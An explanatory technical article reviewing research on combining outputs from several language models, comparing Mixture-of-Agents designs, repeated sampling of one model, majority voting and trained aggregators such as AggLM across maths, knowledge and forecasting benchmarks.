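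With three models, one gets the best and worst attempts so far, another gets the two best, and the third gets the two worst. If the first layer's scores were 8, 6 and 3, the models would get 8 and 3, 8 and 6, and 6 and 3. By the fourth layer, the program chooses from nine attempts, including those from the first layer. Each model's instructions are to build on what the high-scoring attempts did well, avoid the mistakes of the low-scoring ones, and do its own reasoning. At the end, the aggregator gets all three kinds of selection and writes the answer.

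Ping and colleagues tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks: maths, general knowledge, formal logic, code and common sense. They count only the proposers' layers, so their one-layer system has a set of candidates and one merge. Averaging their results over the five benchmarks gives these accuracies:

| Design | 1 layer | 3 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
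| Mixture-of-Agents | 59.6% | 62.7% | 55.6% |
| RMoA | 60.7% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Attention-MoA | 61.4% | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| ReM-MoA | 62.4% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| ReM-MoA with a trained reviewer | 62.7% | 70.2% | 76.3% |

Plain layering did worse with nine layers than with one. ReM-MoA kept improving as it gained layers, and its average lead over the strongest rival on each benchmark grew from 0.84 points at one layer to 4.92 at nine. The lead was largest on formal logic, at 7.3 points. On general knowledge and common sense, ReM-MoA had nearly stopped improving by the ninth layer.

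Ping and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and measured how much benchmark scores fell at nine layers. Limiting the memory to the previous layer lowered scores by 4.28 points on average. Giving all three models the same selection lowered them by 2.50, and leaving out the reviewer's explanations lowered them by 1.52. The reviewer was trained on GPT-5.5's ratings of attempts on 500 problems. This trained reviewer raised scores by up to 3 points per benchmark, and a version trained without examples from the tested subject kept about 44% of the average gain.

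Reviewing costs one extra call per layer. At nine layers that comes to 37 calls per question, compared with 28 for the plain design.

Ping and colleagues don't report what any of the three models scores alone, so their results show that ReM-MoA is the best of these ways to merge, but not by how much it beats the best single model. The results could also depend heavily on the models being small and the questions having answers that a program can check. RMoA beat the plain Mixture-of-Agents at every depth in this experiment, but lost to it by 10 points in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the aggregator and open-ended requests. Small models may need a system that filters what they read, while a strong aggregator may do better with the full text of every candidate.

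## Is it better to mix different models or to sample the best one several times?

LLM-Blender and Mixture-of-Agents both merge answers from different models. A program could instead ask one strong model six times and merge the results. Those answers would be more alike, but none would come from a weak model. The choice depends on whether the extra variety from mixing models improves the merged answer more than the weaker models' answers harm it.

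### The first comparison favoured mixing

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of pool with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator and a single merge. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Candidates | From different models | All from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Different models won at every size, and Wang and colleagues recommended large, varied panels.

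Wang and colleagues didn't name the model in the last column. It was probably Qwen1.5-110B, which also scored 56.7% as the only proposer. WizardLM scored 63.8% as the only proposer, 2.5 points above the mixture of all six. The six single-model pools averaged 57.4%, so the mixture scored higher than the average single-model pool but lower than the best one. Wang and colleagues reported these numbers in the next table but used them only to discuss which models suit which role.

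### Self-MoA: six samples of the strongest model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested *Self-MoA*, a design that repeatedly samples only the strongest proposer. WizardLM answered each AlpacaEval question six times, and Qwen1.5-110B merged the answers using the Mixture-of-Agents prompt.

| System | Win rate | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM alone | 53.1% | 1 |
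| Six different models, one merge | 59.1% | 7 |
| Six different models, two rounds of merging | 65.4% | 13 |
| Six WizardLM samples, one merge | 65.7% | 7 |

Self-MoA beat the mixture by 6.6 points for the same number of calls. It also matched the deeper mixture with about half the calls.

The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. Wang and colleagues got 61.3% from what looks like the same six-model mixture, which reduces the lead to 4.4 points. In their own results for both pools, the lead is 2.5 points.

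This version of Self-MoA also used more than one model. WizardLM wrote the answers, which it did best, and Qwen merged them because WizardLM was a poor aggregator. To test one model doing both jobs, Li and colleagues took two fine-tuned versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model, then at the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and had each merge four of its own answers. One rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains are much smaller than the 12.6-point difference between WizardLM alone and the merged WizardLM answers.

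The two designs scored nearly the same on MT-Bench, with 9.13 for Self-MoA and 9.06 for the mixture after one merge. With another layer, the mixture scored 9.25.

Li and colleagues then tried to give mixing a better chance by using three small models with different strengths. Of the three, Qwen2-7B was the best at MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was the best at CRUX, a test of predicting the input or output of short Python functions, and Qwen2-Math-7B was the best at the competition problems in MATH. They tried 13 ways to divide six proposer slots among the three models, with Qwen2-7B merging the answers.

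| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 66.16% | 49.51% | 69.57% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.90% | 47.00% | 67.62% |
| Samples of the best model, merged by Qwen2-7B | 69.01% | 50.75% | 68.42% |
| Samples of the best model, merged by that model | 69.01% | 52.62% | 69.80% |

On code and maths, all 13 mixtures scored below the specialist working alone, so someone who knew which model to ask would have done better with one call to it than with a mixture's seven. Self-MoA beat the specialist by about 3 points on general knowledge and code, but by only 0.23 on maths, where the maths model's short context left room for only three samples. When Qwen2-7B merged the maths answers, the result was worse than a single answer from the maths model, probably because Qwen2-7B was much weaker at maths.

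### Quality against diversity

To explain these results, Li and colleagues measured two properties of each pool of six candidates. The first, *quality*, is the average accuracy of the proposers when each answers alone. On MMLU, quality is 66.2 for six samples of Qwen2-7B and 60.5 for two samples from each of the three models.

*Diversity* is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers the pool really contains. It starts from a matrix of the similarity between every pair of answers. The matrix, divided by the number of answers n, has eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ that add up to 1, and the score is

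exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Six identical answers score 1, and six answers with nothing in common score 6. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is about 1.38. Li and colleagues calculated the score for each question and averaged the results over the benchmark.

They built more than 70 pools for each benchmark by varying both the mixture and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Then they fitted a line:

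t = αq + βd + γ

Here t is the accuracy of the merged answers, q is quality, d is diversity and γ is a constant. Both q and d are measured in standard deviations across the pools, which makes α and β comparable.

| Benchmark | α (quality) | β (diversity) | α / β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 3.2 | 0.69 |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 1.7 | 0.76 |

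R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. Both coefficients are positive on every benchmark, so diversity helps when quality stays the same. But quality matters more. On CRUX, a pool one standard deviation lower in quality needs 3.2 standard deviations more diversity to reach the same accuracy. Adding a different model usually raises d and lowers q, and on these benchmarks the drop in q usually affected accuracy more.

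Unweighted average accuracy may not be the best definition of quality. When Li and colleagues gave more weight to the strongest proposers, R² on MMLU rose from 0.77 to 0.90, as one would expect if the aggregator relies more on the better answers. The same change lowered R² on MATH. They think this is because Qwen2-7B was too weak at maths to recognise the better answers.

I would not carry the coefficients over to other models, since they come from three small models and mostly one aggregator.

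### When a second model helped

Since diversity helps at equal quality, mixing should win when the models are about equally good but good at different things. Li and colleagues created such a case by pooling the questions from all three benchmarks and not telling the system which benchmark a question came from. The best single model, DeepSeek-Coder, averaged 54.74%. Merging six of its samples (Self-MoA) raised the score to 59.69%. The best mixture, with three samples from the maths model and three from the coding model, scored 60.04%. Only two of the 13 mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. When the benchmarks were reweighted so that CRUX counted for less, the larger lead grew to 0.71 points.

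That is a small gain, especially for the best of 13 attempts. Sampling the right specialist for each question would have scored 63.81%, a gain about ten times as large as the one from mixing.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B, two general models that both score about 66% on MMLU, gave a similar result. When Qwen merged six answers, the score was 70.73% with three from each model, 69.01% with all six from Qwen and 71.27% with all six from Llama. Qwen did better with Llama's answers than with its own, so some of the benefit of a second model may come from having one model write the answers and the other merge them.

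Li and colleagues also tested adding a second model late in the process. Their sequential version, Self-MoA-Seq, gets around the limit on how much text an aggregator can read at once (8,192 tokens for Gemma 2). At each step, the aggregator reads three new samples and three copies of the current merged answer, which bias it towards keeping that answer. Its output replaces the old merged answer, and the process repeats with the next three samples.

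With 6 to 30 samples, the sequential version did as well as or slightly better than merging everything at once. Extra samples sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, so there was no best number. After 30 Qwen2-7B samples on MMLU, adding answers from the equally good Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which scores 5 points lower on this test, reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

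Li and colleagues' work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but its models date from 2024 and most are small. Weak proposers also did harm in later experiments with other models. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), a panel of three proposers with 70 billion parameters each scored 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A panel of three such models and two with 8 billion parameters each scored 67.5%, even though it had more layers.

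Mixing can help when one model has a specific weakness that another can cover. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned well but often broke the required format for a move. When GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker reasoner that follows instructions well, merged their answers, the system won significantly more games than the reasoning models did alone.

### The best pool depends on the task

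*Balancing Act* (Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a simple search to choose the pool of models. The search started with the six models from the original Mixture-of-Agents. After each run, it replaced the model that seemed to help least with another copy of the one that seemed to help most.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the search ended with copies of a single model, and accuracy rose from 93.48% to 96.21%. The same pool's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 59.59% to 55.87%. When the search optimised for AlpacaEval instead, that score rose to 61.74%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 91.36%, below the 93.0% that Llama 3 70B scores alone. Abdulaal and colleagues tuned and tested each pool on the same benchmark, so the gains are probably slightly overstated, but this doesn't affect the losses on the other benchmark.

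They also filtered the candidates without changing the models. One filter dropped the two answers that differed most in meaning from the rest. This slightly raised scores on maths (from 55.22% to 56.35% on MATH) and slightly lowered them on open-ended requests. The opposite filter dropped the two most typical answers to make the pool more varied. It lowered scores on six of seven benchmarks, by as much as 6.1%, and left GSM8K about the same. An answer that differs from the rest is often wrong, and the aggregator can check it against the answers that agree.

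Their final system chose models for each question according to the skills the question seemed to need. On Big Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, it scored 86.05%, compared with 83.81% for the fixed mixture and 84.55% for Llama 3 alone. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the aggregator, it scored 93.12%, compared with 93.11% for Claude alone.

### A mixed pool contains more right answers, but they are hard to find

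The best argument for mixing is that one model can sometimes answer questions that another can't. *Reasoning Consensus* measured this in 2026 with four small open models on seven benchmarks. A mixed pool of 12 answers, three from each model, contained at least one correct answer for 93.6% of questions, compared with 83.4% to 87.0% for 12 answers from one model, depending on the model. Correct solutions from different models also shared fewer reasoning steps (28.5%, compared with 36.9% for solutions from the same model).

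Voting gained very little accuracy from this. The mixed pool's majority answer was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the best single-model pools. On each of the seven benchmarks, at least one single-model pool had a more accurate majority answer than the mixed pool. The mixed pool was slightly ahead overall only because no one model was best on every benchmark, so mixing protected against picking the wrong model.

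The 93.6% figure also overstates the pool's knowledge. On a question with four options, 12 blind guesses would include the right one about 97% of the time. A pool can therefore contain a correct answer more often just because its answers vary more. Among the single-model pools, OLMo's contained a correct answer most often (87.0%) but had the least accurate majority vote (57.6%).

### Different models make the same mistakes

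Mixing would work better if models failed independently, because the aggregator could then treat agreement as evidence that an answer is correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this with the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On the first leaderboard this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

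Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often, while having the same developer added 2.2 points. On the first leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points and having the same developer added 6.6. If better models do make more similar mistakes, replacing a panel's weak members with strong ones raises its quality but reduces its diversity.

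Newer tests in narrower fields point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. Some of that gap must come from giving weak models an equal vote, and not only from shared errors.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The errors of two different models had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.69 after removing a general trend with the size of the number. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

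Shared errors limit how much adding models can help. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, when every pair of models has the same positive correlation, the error rate of even the best possible combination stays above a fixed floor, however many models are added. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and each model is wrong 20% of the time. A majority vote of infinitely many models is still wrong about 12% of the time if the correlation in the underlying noise is 0.5, and about 17% of the time if it is 0.8. The proof assumes that the aggregator sees only the final answers, so one that can check the reasoning might get below the floor.

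Choosing models for their diversity hasn't helped much so far. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a Vendi score to find the 200 most diverse five-model panels. Models in these panels gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than those in equally capable panels, but the intervals around the difference included zero. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that groups of models from different families still repeated the same security flaws in code and the same biases in hiring.

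### Forecasts: a case where the trade-off is exact

When models forecast the probability of an event, a program can merge their answers by arithmetic, without an aggregator that writes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. For two forecasts p₁ and p₂ and an outcome y, the squared error of their average m is

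(m − y)² = ½[(p₁ − y)² + (p₂ − y)²] − ¼(p₁ − p₂)²

The first term is the average quality of the two forecasts, and the second is a bonus for disagreement. If the event happens and the forecasts were 0.9 and 0.5, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The bonus lowers this by 0.04, so the merged forecast has an error of 0.09. That is better than the two forecasts' average error but worse than the better forecast's error. Over many questions, the simple average beats the better forecaster only if the gap between their Brier scores is less than half their average squared disagreement.

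*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker forecasters could match a stronger one. The researchers sorted 70 model configurations into 16 overlapping groups, with the configurations in each group having answered the same questions, and tested all 1,121 pairs that left out the group's best forecaster. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best forecaster. These pairs used a weighted sum, with weights fitted on half of the questions.

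Peng and colleagues found the winning pairs by looking at the test results, so a user would have had to guess which pair to trust. Only 28.1% of the pairs matched the best forecaster with a weighted average, and 6.2% did with a simple average. Weights help because they let the program discount a weaker model, which an aggregator reading unlabelled essays can't easily do. Combining more than two models added little. The number of groups with a successful combination was 11 for two models, 12 for three, and 11 each for four and five.

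Merging did particularly well on finance questions. The best single forecasters there had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so they were easier to beat.

### Selection needs variety more than synthesis does

Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that the quality of the aggregator explains why Wang and colleagues favoured mixing models and Li and colleagues favoured sampling one model several times. This can't be the whole explanation, because both groups used the same aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, on the same benchmark. They differed in which model they sampled repeatedly.

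Their experiment shows that a selector, which picks one answer, needs a different pool of candidates from an aggregator, which writes a new one. When judges picked the best of three answers from Claude Opus, the result was no better than a single Opus answer (a win rate of 0.512, compared with 0.810 for three different models). Independent judges called every comparison between the three Opus answers a tie. Adding the much weaker Claude Haiku to the mixed team was associated with a higher win rate, though Maryanskyy and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. A selector can ignore a bad answer, but an aggregator that rewrites everything may include parts of it.

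Merging several answers from the same model can help, especially on research tasks, where each attempt may search differently and find different sources. OpenRouter's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 merged two of its own answers to each DRACO research question. The merged answers scored 65.5%, against 58.8% for a single answer. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, still got higher scores from a panel of different models.

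## When there is one right answer, does synthesis beat a vote?

When a question has one right answer, a program can pick the most common answer, which is usually a good one. Merging the answers instead takes an extra call to a model, the aggregator. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an aggregator that is only prompted does about as well as the vote, and that a trained or carefully controlled one does a few points better.

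### Why a vote is hard to beat

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out what happens when independent voters are each right more often than not. If a question has two possible answers and every voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. The voters don't have to be equally good. Fadnavis, in *The Aggregation Problem*, gives a version in which only their average accuracy has to be above one half. With K voters and average accuracy p̄, the chance that the majority is right is at least

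1 − exp(−2K(p̄ − ½)²)

Most maths problems have far more than two possible answers, which makes voting easier still. If three of eight attempts reach the right number and the other five reach five different wrong ones, the right number wins the vote even though most attempts were wrong.

More sophisticated ways of counting votes have improved accuracy only slightly. The best weight for a model's vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy, so one model that is right 90% of the time would outvote five that are right 60% of the time. These accuracies are unknown for a new set of questions, but *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimates them from how the models' answers correlate, without using any correct answers. Its weighted votes generally beat the plain vote. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled 128 answers to each MMLU-Pro question and let a minority answer win if its solutions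 closely resembled one another while the majority's varied widely. This beat the plain vote by 1.5 points, and they found no other method that closed the gap to a perfect selector without training or correct answers.

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* proves that majority voting can have the smallest worst-case loss of any rule. This holds when the voters get independent information of the same quality but act on it with enough randomness.

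### How a vote goes wrong

The most obvious way a vote can fail is for the right answer to be outvoted. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, measured how often this happens on 220 competition maths problems. They tested every possible group of three from four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, collecting three solutions per model. At least one of the nine solutions was right for 83.6% of the problems, but the majority vote was right for only 72.2%, so it missed an available right answer on about one problem in nine. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this gap because, unlike on a multiple-choice test, a blind guess at a competition problem is almost never right.

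A correct answer can lose the vote because a model's attempts aren't independent. *ARBITER* (2026) found that one model's attempts at a question gather in a few clusters, each made up of one final answer and the solutions that lead to it. The vote returns the most stable cluster, which may not be the correct one. Drawing more samples only makes the biggest cluster's lead more certain. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) studies voting as the number of samples grows without limit, and uses agreement among the answers to decide when to stop sampling.

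*TRACE* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the damage. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, the vote is worth about as much as one among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, nine voters are worth 1.8, and no number of voters is worth more than two. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) tested several ways to exploit agreement on facts, common sense and expert questions, where nothing outside the models checks the answers. They included confidence weighting and the "surprisingly popular" rule, which favours answers that turn out more common than the voters predicted. The wisdom of crowds didn't carry over to language models.

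A vote can also fail when correct answers are written differently. Suppose three of eight attempts are right but give the answer as 0.5, 1/2 and 50%, two share the wrong answer 0.4, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. A vote that counts only exact matches picks 0.4. For numbers, a program that checks whether two expressions are equal solves the problem. Such a program can't match two correct proofs or diagnoses in different words, so an aggregator that reads the answers has an advantage there simply by recognizing that they mean the same thing.

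Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, write the accuracy of any such system as a product:

accuracy = C × η

C is the chance that at least one candidate is right, and η is the accuracy of the final answer divided by C. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, C was 0.836, so the vote's η was about 0.86. Selection can't raise η above 1, but synthesis can. The best way to raise η is a real check, such as running each candidate program and passing on the test results. Extra rounds of synthesis add less. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Yang and colleagues' system improved from 83.6% accuracy with one round to 84.6% with three.

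*Multi-LLM Collaborative Search for Complex Problem Solving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests merging first and voting afterwards. Suppose three models answer and only one is right. Each model then reads all three answers and writes a new one, and the vote counts all six. If the two wrong models switch to the right answer, four of the six are right and the vote comes out right. But if the right model switches to the other two models' answer, five of the six are wrong. The paper's system uses several small models to propose and merge the steps of a search, and it beat the same search with a single model by an average of 1.71%.

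### Recovery and retention

Lee and colleagues use two measures to score methods that could replace the vote. *Recovery* is accuracy on the problems where some candidate was right but the vote was wrong. *Retention* is accuracy on the problems the vote got right. The vote has a recovery of 0% and a retention of 100%.

A point of retention affects overall accuracy more than a point of recovery. On these problems the vote was right 72.2% of the time, and in another 11.4% the vote was wrong but at least one candidate answer was correct. Each percentage point of recovery therefore adds 0.114 points to overall accuracy, while each point of lost retention subtracts 0.722. A new method has to gain more than six points of recovery for every point of retention it loses, so an aggregator that overrules the majority too readily will do worse than a vote.

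Neither number covers the 16.4% of problems where every candidate was wrong and only synthesis could help.

### AggLM: training an aggregator on cases where the majority is wrong

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained an aggregator, AggLM, to judge when to side with the majority. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and about 40,000 maths problems with known answers.

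1. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each problem, which a program divided into 16 sets of eight.
2. The program labelled a set *hard* if its most common answer was wrong and *easy* otherwise. It kept all the hard sets and added one easy set for every two hard ones, which gave 446,220 training examples.
3. The aggregator read the problem and the eight solutions, reasoned about them and wrote its own solution. Its prompt warned that any, all or none of the eight might be correct, and asked it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas.
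4. It received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Reinforcement learning then made the kinds of output that earned rewards more likely.

They tested it on four high-school maths competitions, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, with eight solutions per problem from the same 1.7B model. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
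|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.91 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 22.84 |
| Majority vote | 67.92 | 45.89 | 29.01 | 26.72 |
| Best solution according to a 72B reward model | 56.64 | 40.35 | 29.58 | 21.99 |
| Untrained aggregator with the same prompt | 63.57 | 44.85 | 29.52 | 27.91 |
| AggLM | 70.69 | 50.00 | 33.34 | 32.07 |
| At least one of the eight correct | 76.48 | 61.38 | 36.67 | 44.27 |

An aggregator that was only prompted, not trained, did no better than voting. It scored lower than the vote on both AIME editions and higher by about a point or less on both HMMT editions. Training added 4 to 7 points, so the trained aggregator, AggLM, beat the vote by 3 to 5 points. On AIME25, this closed about a quarter of the gap between the vote and a perfect selector. The reward model mostly did worse than the vote, although it is more than 40 times the size of AggLM.

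To test whether the extra maths practice explained the improvement, Zhao and colleagues trained the model that writes the solutions on the same problems. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME25 rose only from 35.68% to 37.19%. They also trained one model to both write and merge solutions, and it merged almost as well as the dedicated aggregator, scoring 49.39% on AIME25.

#### The mix of easy and hard cases

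Most of the benefit depended on the balance of the training data. Zhao and colleagues always kept every hard set and varied how many easy ones they added:

| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | AIME25 | HMMT24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.06 | 27.80 |
| 5 | 48.65 | 33.31 |
| 50 | 50.00 | 33.34 |
| 270 (no filtering) | 46.70 | 30.01 |
| Untrained | 44.85 | 29.52 |

In the unfiltered data, the majority is right in nearly three sets out of four, so an aggregator can earn most of the rewards by copying it and gets little practice at finding a correct minority. If the aggregator trains only on hard sets, rewards are rare and copying the majority is never rewarded. That is poor preparation for a test in which the majority is often right, and on HMMT24 it left the model worse than no training at all. Adding anywhere from 5 to 50 easy sets per 100 hard ones worked about equally well, so a few easy sets seem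 to be enough to teach the aggregator that the majority is often right.

AggLM's lead over the vote was largest when the most common answer appeared only a few times among the eight. The lead shrank as the majority grew, until the two methods performed equally. High recovery and high retention would produce roughly this pattern, but Zhao and colleagues didn't report either number.

#### Stronger and weaker candidates

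AggLM also improved on the vote when the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, a larger model. The gains were 0.8 and 1.0 points on the two AIME editions and 8.4 and 4.3 points on the two HMMT editions. On AIME25 the vote already scored 78.70% and a perfect selector would have scored 83.54%, so there was less room for improvement. AggLM improved the answers of a model that does much better alone, which suggests that checking eight solutions is easier than producing one.

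A third test used the 1.7B model without its usual long reasoning before answering. On AIME25, a single attempt was right 10.00% of the time, the vote 15.42% and AggLM 19.77%. On HMMT24, AggLM scored 17.03%, above the 16.09% that a perfect selector would get, so it must have solved some problems that all eight attempts got wrong.

The aggregator still did worse than the same 1.7B model reasoning without any candidates, which scored 35.68% on AIME25 and 22.45% on HMMT24 in the first table. This is probably because the aggregator, given eight poor solutions to read, wrote only about a third as much as when it solves a problem itself. Someone with a reasoning model and poor candidates would do better to discard the candidates and have the model solve the problem from scratch.

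#### An answer that no candidate had

In one published example, AggLM was given eight solutions to an AIME problem about the area of a region in a plane. All eight were wrong, with answers that included 15, 28 and 508. AggLM worked out the corners of the triangle and found an area of 507√3, which gives an answer of 507 + 3 = 510. Because none of the solutions agreed with it, AggLM reconsidered 508, but it kept 510, which is correct.

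Its written solution mislabels two sides of the triangle, though the area is still correct. The reward depends only on the final number, so training cannot discourage such mistakes. They might matter to a user who wants to learn the method rather than just get the answer.

#### How far the result reaches

Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Zhao and colleagues averaged over many sets of solutions, which removes most of the sampling luck but can't make 30 problems representative. The one-point lead with the 8B model on AIME25 therefore means little. It is more convincing that AggLM beat the vote in all 12 combinations of competition and candidate type. These results come from models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. The training reward depends on such answers, so the method doesn't transfer directly to questions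 whose answers can't be checked.

### Overruling a unanimous answer

When all the candidates agree, a vote can only return their shared answer. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, argue that an aggregator should still read the candidates. When they gave an aggregator the complete reasoning behind each answer, it sometimes found the correct solution even though every candidate had reached the same wrong one. These corrections consistently outweighed the cases where it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

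AggLM read finished solutions without the long reasoning that produced them, because its prompt held at most 16,384 tokens and the model needed about 10,000 to solve a single problem.

Fadnavis and colleagues attribute the gain to the aggregator's ability to use partly correct reasoning. They had one model answer several rewordings of the same question. Rewording didn't make the errors less correlated, so it didn't raise the maximum accuracy of a vote. But it did make the reasoning more varied, and the aggregator could take a correct intermediate step from a chain of reasoning that went wrong later. Their one-model system scored 91.1% on 90 AIME problems and 73.2% on the 198 hard science questions of GPQA. It beat panels of different models, much as Self-MoA did for Li and colleagues.

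The aggregator runs even when the candidates agree. A refinement step anchored to the majority answer comes with a proof that it doesn't make results worse. Such a guarantee must hold only on average or depend on an assumption about the aggregator, because an aggregator that sometimes overrules a unanimous answer will sometimes overrule a correct one.

When the models agree, an aggregator beats a vote only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose unanimous answers are right 95% of the time. An aggregator that fixes a fifth of the wrong ones adds 1 percentage point of accuracy, but spoiling about 1.05% of the right ones would cancel that gain. Stronger models are right more often when they agree, which leaves the aggregator less room for error.

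Other results make it less clear that reading the full reasoning helps. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) looked at questions where a model had reached one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end. Three other models read the complete reasoning and decided between the two. They chose the final answer in more than 90% of cases and rarely chose the intermediate answer when it was correct. The paper recommends having the outside models solve the question independently instead. Both answers came from a single attempt by one model, so the result doesn't directly contradict *Beyond Consensus*. But it suggests that a long argument persuades the model reading it whether or not the argument is correct.

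*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) adds the practical objection that the text to read grows with every candidate, which makes it harder to find where the candidates really disagree. The case for reading everything may be stronger for agents with tools. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, the aggregator sometimes chose an answer that only a minority of attempts had reached, and sometimes built a correct answer from attempts that were all wrong. Those examples come from a review of its successes, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

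### What sways an aggregator besides the reasoning

An aggregator that reads solutions can be wrong for reasons a vote can't, such as preferring a particular writing style or whichever solution comes first in the prompt. It can also end up following the majority, because an answer reached by six of nine solutions appears six times in its prompt.

Lee and colleagues directly measured how repetition affects a model's choice. They showed a model one solution for each distinct answer and had it choose. Then they changed the presentation in one of four ways, asked again, and counted how often the model changed its choice.

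| Second presentation | Wrong choices abandoned | Right choices abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.2% | 11.7% |
| Solutions in reverse order | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| Strongest rival's solution pasted in twice | 56.2% | 18.9% |
| A second, different solution for the strongest rival | 59.8% | 19.1% |

Pasting in a copy adds no new argument, but it made the models drop 7 more right choices in every hundred than asking again did. An aggregator that reads all the candidates under a standard prompt faces this kind of pressure whenever most of the candidates agree.

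The experiment also turned up something useful. Wrong choices gave way about three times as often as right ones, so a choice that survives the pressure is more likely to be correct. Lee and colleagues built their procedure around this:

1. If each model's most common answer is the same, return it.
2. Otherwise, keep one solution for each distinct answer, up to four, and have a model rewrite them all in the same plain prose. The three models then each choose one.
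3. If they disagree, ask each again, with its own choice shown once and the strongest rival shown twice.
4. Return an answer that most of the models back in the second round, provided at least one of them chose it both times. If there isn't one, fall back on counting the models' choices.

Step 2 rewrites the solutions to remove style as a clue. This raised accuracy on the problems that step 1 left open from 61.3% to 63.4%, but Nemotron's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 60.9% when it chose among answers from Phi, GLM and itself. The rewriting also did little to hide which model wrote a solution. A simple classifier that looked at three-character sequences could identify the model 99.2% of the time before the rewriting and 91.9% afterwards.

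Lee and colleagues compared the procedure with three alternatives. *SLM-MUX* (2025) returns the most common answer from the model whose answers agreed with each other most. Multi-Agent Verification has each model approve or reject every candidate and returns the one with the most approvals. The third is a vote among nine samples from the best single model, which they could identify only after seeing the scores. The last column of the table combines retention and recovery into a rough overall accuracy, using the 72.2% and 11.4% above.

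| Method | Recovery | Retention | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Lee and colleagues' procedure | 53.6% | 98.4% | 77.2% |
| Best single model, nine samples | 46.4% | 94.3% | 73.4% |
| *SLM-MUX* | 11.2% | 96.4% | 70.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 40.0% | 89.1% | 68.9% |

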